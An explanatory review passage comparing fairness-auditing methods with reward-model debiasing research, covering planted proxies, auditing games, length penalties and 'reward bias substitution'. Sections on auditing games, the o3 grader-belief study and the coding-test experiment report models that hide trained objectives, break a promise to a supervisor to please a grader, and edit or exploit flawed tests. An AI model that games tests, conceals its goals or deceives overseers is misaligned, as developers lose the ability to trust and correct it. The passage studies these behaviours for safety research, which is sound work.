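The researchers trained a policy based on Llama 3 8B against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With a standard reward model, for 92.67% of prompts, all 50 answers contained the phrase. The figure was 62.64% with the overall penalty and 19.78% with the split penalty.

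This measure probably exaggerates the improvement, because a prompt is not counted if even one of its answers lacks the phrase. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a fall from 92.67% to 19.78% would mean that this chance had fallen only from about 99.8% to 97%. The chance probably varies between prompts, so the real reduction may be much larger, but the figures do not show that the policy usually stopped using the phrase. The user's suggestion was also always correct, so the experiment does not test whether the penalty can separate justified from unjustified agreement, which Fein and colleagues' edits failed to do.

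### Reviews, length and discrimination

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues altered three sets of reviews so that the positive ones all mentioned a particular topic, such as food. The model had to classify each review as positive or negative. The table shows their results averaged over the three topics in each set. Bias is the size of the model's tendency to predict one answer when the topic appears, and zero is best. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the topic.

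| Reviews | Standard reward model | Overall penalty | Split penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (businesses) | bias 13.9, accuracy 70.1% | bias 3.8, accuracy 97.7% | bias 0.6, accuracy 98.6% |
| IMDB (films) | bias 18.2, accuracy 73.9% | bias 11.7, accuracy 88.0% | bias 6.2, accuracy 57.6% |
| Amazon (shoes) | bias 9.9, accuracy 67.0% | bias 2.3, accuracy 65.3% | bias 1.8, accuracy 82.4% |

The split penalty reduced bias most in all three sets, but on film reviews it also reduced accuracy to 57.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that mostly guesses will show little bias, so the low bias on film reviews is weak evidence that the penalty works.

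The same paper tested the penalty on two natural biases. For length, the trained policy's answers beat the starting model's more often with either version than with a standard reward model and a simple length penalty. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Nobody had planted this bias, so these rankings could not be compared with a known correct amount of credit for length.

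For the discrimination experiment, the researchers sorted 35,567 preference examples containing demographic terms into 60 combinations of age, gender and race. They tested the resulting policies on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. Explicit prompts stated the person's age, race and gender, while implicit ones gave only an age and a name, such as Wei Li or Carlos Reyes. Lower scores mean the attribute affected decisions less.

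| Policy | Explicit, average | Implicit, gender | Implicit, race | Implicit, age | Implicit, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.334 |
| Standard reward model | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.224 |
| Overall penalty | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| Split penalty | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.158 |

Both penalties halved the explicit score compared with the standard reward model, but neither improved on the policy's score before reinforcement learning. On implicit prompts, the overall penalty halved the average, while the split penalty raised gender bias from 0.181 to 0.264. The result for names is relevant to redundant encoding because the researchers had sorted the training examples by words such as "woman" and "Asian", not by names. The penalty therefore seems to have carried over to a clue it did not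 target. The table has no margins of error, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Why the better version changes

The split penalty did best on the planted phrase, and the overall penalty did best on implicit discrimination. On reviews, the best penalty depended on the dataset. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work, but the way they planted each proxy explains part of it.

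Suppose that an ideal reward model ignores the phrase and gives every preferred answer 1 point and every rejected answer 0. Because 80% of the answers with the phrase are preferred, they average 0.8 points, while those without it average 0.2. The overall penalty penalizes this gap, even though the model ignores the phrase. A model could close the gap by deducting 0.6 points from every answer with the phrase, so a penalty meant to remove a bias toward the phrase could create a bias against it. The split penalty is zero for the ideal model, because preferred answers all score 1 and rejected answers all score 0, with or without the phrase.

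This makes the split penalty the better choice in principle for the planted phrase. It does not explain why the overall penalty left so much of the phrase in place, since an aversion should have removed it. The overall penalty may have been too weak.

The reasoning does not apply to the reviews, because the topic is in the review itself. The review is part of the prompt, so the preferred and rejected answers always share its topic. An ideal reward model would satisfy both versions of the penalty, so the loss of accuracy on films must have another cause, perhaps in how the training went. The two versions also had different strengths, 0.3 for split and 3 for overall on film reviews, so the comparison varies both the type of penalty and its strength.

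A later test by other researchers was less favourable to both. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues planted the same phrase but included prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They varied how often the phrase accompanied the right answer at test time and recorded each reward model's lowest accuracy. In a similar experiment with shoe reviews, positive training reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size.

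| Reward model | Worst accuracy, phrase | Worst accuracy, review topic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| With Wang and colleagues' penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With the penalty, the model was still worse than random on review topics. The penalty may do better elsewhere, because Ng and colleagues were comparing it with their own method and used a much smaller reward model, built on BERT. Their method learns a representation with two parts, one independent of the unwanted attribute and one that may depend on it, and trains the reward model on the independent part. But a reward model trained on both parts reached 0.55 on review topics, compared with 0.31 for the standard model, so most of the gain did not come from discarding the part that may depend on the attribute.

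### Auditing games

In these experiments the researchers told the repair method which attribute to remove. An auditing game tests whether people can find out what has gone wrong without being told. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded.

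*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data among the teams' methods, and reports that success relied heavily on having samples of that data. The one team without samples failed, though a single case is suggestive at most. Access to the data may also have been unusually helpful here, because the model had learned what reward models prefer partly from documents that described those preferences. No document in WebGPT's preference data states that raters favour long answers, so an auditor would have to find that pattern in the raters' choices.

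Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic has since built AI agents to do the auditing, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of them found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The largest comparison of auditing methods is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the behaviour, and then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The behaviours include deferring to users who are wrong, writing the expected test results into programs, and giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

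| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced into the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
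| Activations edited to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's activations. Five tools that used them raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest set of models. The models in this set had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had been trained with a relatively weak method not to confess it. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these five tools than with chat alone.

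Some tools turned up relevant evidence, but the agent did not follow it up. For the model that wrote expected results into its programs, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. An auditor of hiring software could have the same difficulty, because a list of active features does not show which ones lead to an unfair decision.

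Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, applied the auditing approach to demographic bias. They trained medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they used two sets of exam questions that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant characteristic, to check that the characteristic caused the biased answer. An AI agent then tried to discover the bias.

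The agent did better on models that had kept more of their original abilities and ways of writing. Similarly, among 19 existing models with harmless planted habits, the habits showed up more clearly in the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, when a model had kept more of its general knowledge. The correlation was 0.76. A model from a third set, trained to answer only "yes" or "no" to questions about buying a car, gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one. A detection method's score on a planted proxy therefore depends partly on how carefully the proxy was planted.

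### Planting a belief about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a tendency that nobody had planted. A model trained by reinforcement learning might do what its developers want, or it might do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

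The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on this information. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

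gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it and users do not − rate when users want it and the grader does not

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The test must set the grader's preference against the users' because, when the researchers described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everybody shared it, and the test could not identify whom the models were trying to please. The researchers checked the full method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right party in nearly all comparisons, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

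They then applied it to several checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. This time the documents described OpenAI's leadership and the grader as favoring opposite choices between honesty and completing the task.

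| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader far more closely. During training, the gap also grew on a second honesty test, which involved falsifying reports, and on average across 14 coding tests. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the change was not just a general increase in responsiveness to the documents.

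Training in reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two open models for passing tests until they learned to edit the tests. On short coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in its reward-hacking version, but rose only from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model. They also had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked, so finding no gap in a new model might just mean that the documents had failed. Still, only the belief was artificial, and o3's tendency to act on it came from ordinary reinforcement learning, so this is stronger evidence about real models than a planted phrase can provide.

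A fairness auditor could use the same design to study why a hiring model uses a feature. The auditor could invent a college, then teach one copy of the model that most of its students are Black and another copy that most are White. If the two copies treated the college's graduates differently, the model would be using the college because of its link to race, which Tschantz calls capacity-induced use. Swapping real colleges would give less clear evidence of this, because they also differ in prestige and location.

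### Learning what a test accepts

Planting a known flaw can also show when a model begins to exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with automatic tests that had three deliberate gaps. One gap let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used in training, showed which of the passing programs were correct.

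The researchers probed the model's activations and also questioned it about a fixed set of solutions throughout training. Two other language models graded the replies. The model first gave good judgements of correctness at about step 27, good predictions of what the tests would accept at step 47, and good explanations of how to exploit them at step 103. It began to cheat frequently only at about step 164.

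The replies helped to predict cheating that had not yet started. One score combined the three abilities by measuring the share of known cheats on which the model did well at all three. For some checkpoints, this score was a better guide to later cheating than the current rate of cheating. Checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time but had high scores cheated 37% of the time twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already cheated 15–30% of the time but had low scores.

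Correcting the tests nearly stopped the cheating but did not remove the ability. At about step 180, when the model was cheating 40% of the time, the researchers switched to the complete tests. Cheating fell to 3%, while the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to emerge the first time. In separate runs, they closed two of the three gaps, and the model exploited whichever one was left open.

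When the researchers removed the activation directions for all three abilities, cheating fell by 26 percentage points and general coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, but the model also failed more problems without cheating. They therefore treat the result as evidence that the abilities contribute to cheating, not as a ready-made fix. The forecasts also come from a setting with three known gaps, and they may work less well for a gap nobody has thought to ask about.

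### Planted and natural proxies

A planted proxy is usually one conspicuous feature, whereas a natural one can be spread over many. Wang and colleagues' phrase picked out the preferred answer 80% of the time. A majority vote of seventeen independent clues, each right 60% of the time, would be about as accurate. Deleting the phrase would reduce accuracy to chance for a model that relied on it alone, while deleting one of the seventeen clues would lower accuracy only from about 80% to 79%. A method that looks for one influential feature could therefore detect the phrase perfectly and miss all the clues. Amazon's hiring tool was closer to the case with many clues, because it used a long list of verbs slightly more typical of men.

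Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a model with a planted behaviour may also be easier to audit than one in which bad behaviour emerged more diffusely, because training on a narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of the model's representations.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that arose naturally. They ran models on real users' prompts, picked out surprising responses and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Three tools that read activations, all useful in earlier auditing games, did not improve its predictions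 over reading the conversation alone.

The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For edits that changed a behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This task differs from finding a hidden objective, so planting may not fully explain the contrast with auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the agent edit activations, which excludes methods such as removing a direction.

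Researchers could make a planted proxy more realistic by spreading it across many words. For example, they could make fifty words each slightly more common in the CVs of successful applicants from one group, then test whether a method detects the group or only a few of the words. Methods that need group labels might do well, because a penalty like Wang and colleagues' compares scores between groups regardless of which words reveal the group. Auditors without such labels, including most auditors of reward models, would have a much harder task.

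## What happens when one proxy is removed

When developers remove one proxy feature, a model may rely more on others that correlate with it. Fairness researchers can calculate this effect exactly for a simple regression. Reward model researchers have recently described a related problem that has a different cause and is harder to detect.

### Dropping a protected attribute from a regression

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from a neighbourhood measure P and a protected attribute A, with every variable scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fitted model is

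Ŷ = b_P·P + b_A·A

If the lender deletes A and fits the model again, the weight on P becomes

b_P + r·b_A

where r is the correlation between P and A. The best linear guess of A from P is r·P, so P takes over that part of A's contribution. If b_P is 0.2, b_A is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the new weight is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Two-thirds of it comes from P's link to the attribute the lender deleted.

This can change which applicants get loans. Suppose the model also gives a weight of 0.3 to savings, which are uncorrelated with both P and A. That weight stays the same after the refit. The neighbourhood measure used to count two-thirds as much as savings and now counts twice as much, so an applicant from a low-scoring neighbourhood needs much larger savings to offset the low score.

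Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied how much this matters in practice, using records of almost ten million American mortgages. They compared a traditional statistical model of default with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Neither model needs race as an input, but the forest could reconstruct it from combinations of other features, which they call triangulation. The forest could also fit the relationship between permitted features and default more closely, which they call flexibility. Mainly because of flexibility, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to the random forest, and the simulated gaps in interest rates widened.

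A more flexible model can widen a gap between groups without any information about race. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, medium and high debt, with default risks of 2%, 2% and 8%. A straight line fitted to these risks gives estimates of 1%, 4% and 7%. A flexible model corrects all three, which helps borrowers with medium debt and hurts the rest. A group with few medium-debt borrowers will therefore lose on average. So a wider gap after a change of model does not prove that other features are acting as proxies for race.

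Equalising outcomes for one attribute at a time can also leave people unprotected. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) gives the example of a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a classifier that accepts all the Black men and White women and nobody else. The classifier accepts 50% of each race and each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for both attributes even though it rejects every Black woman and every White man.

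An auditor can easily check four subgroups, but ten yes-or-no attributes define over a thousand, many of them too small to measure. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a badly treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case. They proposed training a classifier against an auditing algorithm that repeatedly searches for one. The guarantee covers only the kinds of subgroup the algorithm can represent, and a correction to a reward model has a similar limit.

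### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when developers correct one bias in a reward model and then train a policy against the corrected scores. The basic correction estimates how much the score depends on a feature such as length, using a fixed set of examples (the audit distribution), and subtracts that amount. The researchers then compare two policies, one trained on the original scores and one on the corrected scores. They look at whether the answers really improved and whether any other spurious feature changed:

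| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Reward bias substitution covers the two lower cells on the right. The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution, for instance on whether people or language models judged the examples used to estimate the correction.

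A feature counts as spurious here if it gives no further information about the average true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Length is often not spurious by this definition, because a longer answer may contain more information. A shift towards a partly useful feature does not count as substitution, even if it goes too far, so the table understates how often corrections cause such problems.

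### Why behaviour can move when the other weights do not

Suppose a reward model's score is

R = 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence

with both features measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Their correlation is −0.6, because longer answers tend to be more hedged. When training includes a KL penalty with weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(R/λ). If the features follow a normal distribution, their averages then shift by

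(covariance matrix × reward weights) / λ

With λ = 1, training on the original score gives these shifts:

- Length: 1 × 1 + (−0.6) × 0.5 = 0.7
- Confidence: (−0.6) × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.1

If the developer removes the weight on length, they become:

- Length: 1 × 0 + (−0.6) × 0.5 = −0.3
- Confidence: (−0.6) × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The answers are now shorter and much more confident than the starting model's. The reward for confidence already existed, but the reward for length had cancelled its effect by favouring long, hedged answers.

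In the lending example, the weight on the neighbourhood measure rose because the lender refitted the model, and an auditor could see the rise by inspecting the new model. Here the weight on confidence stays at 0.5, and the behaviour changes because the developer retrains the policy. An auditor who inspects only the corrected reward model will correctly find that the weight on length is gone and nothing else has changed. If developers retrain the reward model on altered data instead of adjusting its scores by subtraction, the remaining weights and the policy's behaviour can both change.

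The effect on quality also depends on the starting model. If length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.3 in that model's answers, removing the weight on length will lower average accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations. If the correlation is −0.3, accuracy will rise by the same amount.

### What a fixed audit can establish

This dependence on the starting model is the basis of the paper's main impossibility result, Theorem 3.9. Lamparth and colleagues constructed one reward model, one correction and one audit distribution, and combined them with four starting models. The reward model adds up length, a second spurious feature and quality, and only quality matters to the true reward. The correction removes length. With λ = 1, the four results are as follows (the proof allows any small positive number where the third row has 0.1):

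| Length's correlation with the second spurious feature | Length's correlation with quality | Change in the second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same examples and reward models, so every score computed on the audit distribution is the same in each, including accuracy, win rates between fixed answers and the correlation with length. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every example.

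The definition counts a change in either direction as "substitution", so the third row qualifies even though the second spurious feature falls. If that feature's correlation with length had the opposite sign, the feature would rise, as confidence did in the earlier calculation, and the proof would still hold.

The theorem shows that a fixed audit can fail to distinguish these outcomes, but audits can still be informative. The proof depends on audit examples that differ from the starting model's answers. If the examples come from the starting model and the auditor knows λ, the auditor can reweight them by exp(R/λ) to estimate how the trained policy will behave. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives. Ordinary audit scores also have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark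 accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well the trained policies performed.

By contrast, Theorem 3.10 shows that an auditor who also has both policies' answers, their true rewards and a list of the spurious features can always tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by changes in the average true reward and the average values of the spurious features. The theorem also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is not always possible in text. For example, a very short answer cannot contain many exclamation marks.

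In practice, nobody has the true reward for open-ended answers or a complete list of features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a good result would establish only "no substitution within the measured panel". Kearns and colleagues' auditor has the same kind of limit with subgroups.

Even when the starting model is fixed, accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the reward scores. If a correction halves every score, each comparison between two answers comes out the same, so accuracy does not change. But training then behaves as if λ had doubled, and the policy stays closer to the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores both before and after a correction.

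### A length penalty in training

To test for substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, against one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four policies at each setting. They measured each policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words, and asked the policy how likely each answer was to be right.

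| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the later changes. With the strongest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right, as the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

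Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. The evidence of harm is good, but the evidence that confidence replaced length is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase. The researchers also did not test whether higher confidence earned more reward in these runs. They inferred it from other work, including Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalise hedged answers. If the small rise in confidence was only a side effect, "overcorrection" might be a better description. The experiment also used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

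The direction of the shift may be hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues cite other researchers who used the same kind of penalty and saw the policy become over-cautious and refuse too much, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. The policy might also shift toward sycophancy. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. But the models' separate one-word verdicts on the same posts showed no reliable relationship with length, and sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

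### Re-testing two published corrections

The same paper re-tested two corrections for length on five reward models. The first, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the activations. The second, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest.

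On a set of general chat prompts, calibration worked very well by its own measure, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 with all answers pooled. But a reward model that picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

The two measures can differ because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, which both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words, which both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four points rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line introduces a bias against length, because the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points lower than the shorter one.

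The next table gives the correlation within prompts for each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate is how often the answer chosen after the correction beat the one chosen before it.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After direction removal | After calibration | Win rate, direction removal | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
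| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Direction removal improved the chosen answers for four of the five models, and calibration made them worse for two. Calibration also reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy at choosing correct answers to math problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and Fein helped develop direction removal, and they did not tune calibration for each reward model, but neither had its developers. Most of the differences in win rate are small. The re-test is good evidence that a correction can pass its own check and still lead a reward model to choose worse answers. However, length was the only feature it measured, so it cannot distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

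### What 30 studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, including the two whose methods they had re-tested, answers became worse in at least one setting. Twelve reported better answers after training but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The other 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

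Singhal and colleagues tried to balance training pairs by length. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13. It also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because the model had learned little besides length.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025), one of the twelve, rewrites answers to create pairs with the same content but different lengths, and pairs of similar length with different content. If changing only the length reverses the reward model's choice in more than half of the rewritten comparisons, the method treats the original choice as biased. It then shortens or lengthens the winning answer to match the loser's length and trains the reward model to prefer the loser. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers, and its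 length-adjusted win rate rose from 19% to 37%.

This is a large improvement, but the reward model could still replace length with another proxy. Kim and colleagues assume that a preference between two answers of about the same length reflects the quality of their content. It could also reflect the answers' confidence or tone, and a reward model trained on such pairs might learn to rely on those instead. Nobody has measured whether the policy's confidence changed.

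These results do not show that the 12 methods failed, because the standard is strict. Almost any change in training will slightly alter some other feature, and a policy that gives better answers is still an improvement even if it becomes a little more confident. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a policy briefly against the corrected reward, or using that reward to choose among many answers, with at least two starting models. Developers would then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as in quality.

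### Fitting with the attribute and then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep other features from acting as proxies for a removed attribute. The analyst fits the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other features' weights don't absorb its effect. When making predictions, the analyst then gives everyone the attribute's average value. One application is predicting which unemployed workers will use up their benefits.

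In the lending example, the average of A is zero, so this gives a prediction of 0.2·P. Its dependence on A is much weaker than if the lender deletes A and refits, but it is also less accurate:

| Method | Average rise in the prediction per standard deviation of A | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|
| Use both P and A | 0.66 | 45% |
| Delete A and refit | 0.48 | 36% |
| Fit with A, then average it out | 0.16 | 20% |

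The remaining 0.16 comes from P's own weight and P's correlation with A. The method therefore stops the model from using P as a stand-in for A but does not remove every difference between groups. It requires data on the protected attribute and assumes that the model has separated the effects of P and A correctly.

Length-controlled evaluation applies almost the same idea to chatbots. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024) fitted a model to predict which of two answers a language-model judge would choose, with the difference in length as one input. They then used it to predict the judge's choice if the lengths were equal. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with a large public ranking, based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

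The adjustment for length is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which telling one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Because the method evaluates answers that a trained policy wrote, it can detect a fall in quality that an audit of the reward model would miss. But it gives a single win rate, which would not show that the policy had become more confident or sycophantic unless the judge penalised this.

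Averaging length out of the reward would not prevent substitution. In the earlier calculation, Pope and Sydnor's method would remove the weight on length and keep the weight on confidence at 0.5. This prevents the change that comes from refitting, but the policy still becomes more confident when the developer retrains it. Removing both weights would leave both averages where they started, but the developer could do this only by already knowing about confidence.

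### Training against many plausible rewards

A developer who does not know which feature will cause trouble could train the policy to do well under many possible rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy reward. They train the policy to maximise its worst-case reward over all reward functions that have a correlation r with the proxy under the base policy.

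Let G be the policy's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations, and let χ² be its distance from the base policy, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The smallest possible true gain, also in standard deviations, is

r·G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

This bound becomes positive at the same value of G as the older one, but above that value its guarantee is somewhat stronger because it gives the exact worst case. If r is 0.6, χ² is 1 and G is 0.9, it guarantees a true gain of 0.19, compared with 0.17 from the older bound.

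Optimising the worst-case reward across plausible reward functions could reduce substitution, because a policy gains little from becoming more confident if some of those functions penalise confidence. Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in several simulated environments, which is expected because it optimises the worst case. It also achieved higher and more consistent rewards over a range of correlations.

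The developer still has to choose r without observing the true reward. If r is too high, the set of plausible rewards may exclude the true one, and if r is too low, the policy will hardly improve on the base policy. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets developers see which features the worst-case reward penalises. But it again needs a list of features, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that it performs worse on features outside that list.

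### Collecting labels where the policy may go

Another approach is to have experts label a limited number of the answers a policy is likely to give after training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a cheap judge, such as a language model, that developers recalibrate with a few expert labels before training a policy against it. Developers often collect these labels on answers the policy gives before that training. If the judge overrates a rare kind of bad answer, few of the labels will reveal the error, and training will then make such answers common.

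The method, envelope sampling, covers all the rewards within a certain distance of the current judge. For each answer, it finds the highest probability that a model trained on any one of those rewards would give that answer, then samples answers in proportion to these probabilities. In practice, developers can train a model against the current judge, sample from it, and keep its rarer answers more often than its common ones.

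The paper illustrates the savings in labels with a simplified case. There is one good answer and 100 bad ones that the judge overrates, and the starting model gives a bad answer 1% of the time. By the paper's bounds, if training is strong enough to exploit the judge's errors, even 7,000 labels on the starting model's answers would leave at least a 95% chance that the trained policy gives bad answers more than 10% of the time. About 1,540 labels from envelope sampling would give at least a 95% chance of keeping the rate below the original 1%.

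Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested envelope sampling on writing clinical notes and on a sycophancy task. It reduced reward hacking, while recalibrating the judge with labels on the starting model's answers left reward hacking in place. With envelope sampling, nobody has to list the spurious features first, because an expert can mark an answer as bad without saying whether length or confidence caused the judge's error. But the guarantee requires the experts' true reward to be close to the current judge's, which developers usually cannot verify. If the judge is badly wrong about some kind of answer, the sample may contain too few examples of that kind to correct the error.
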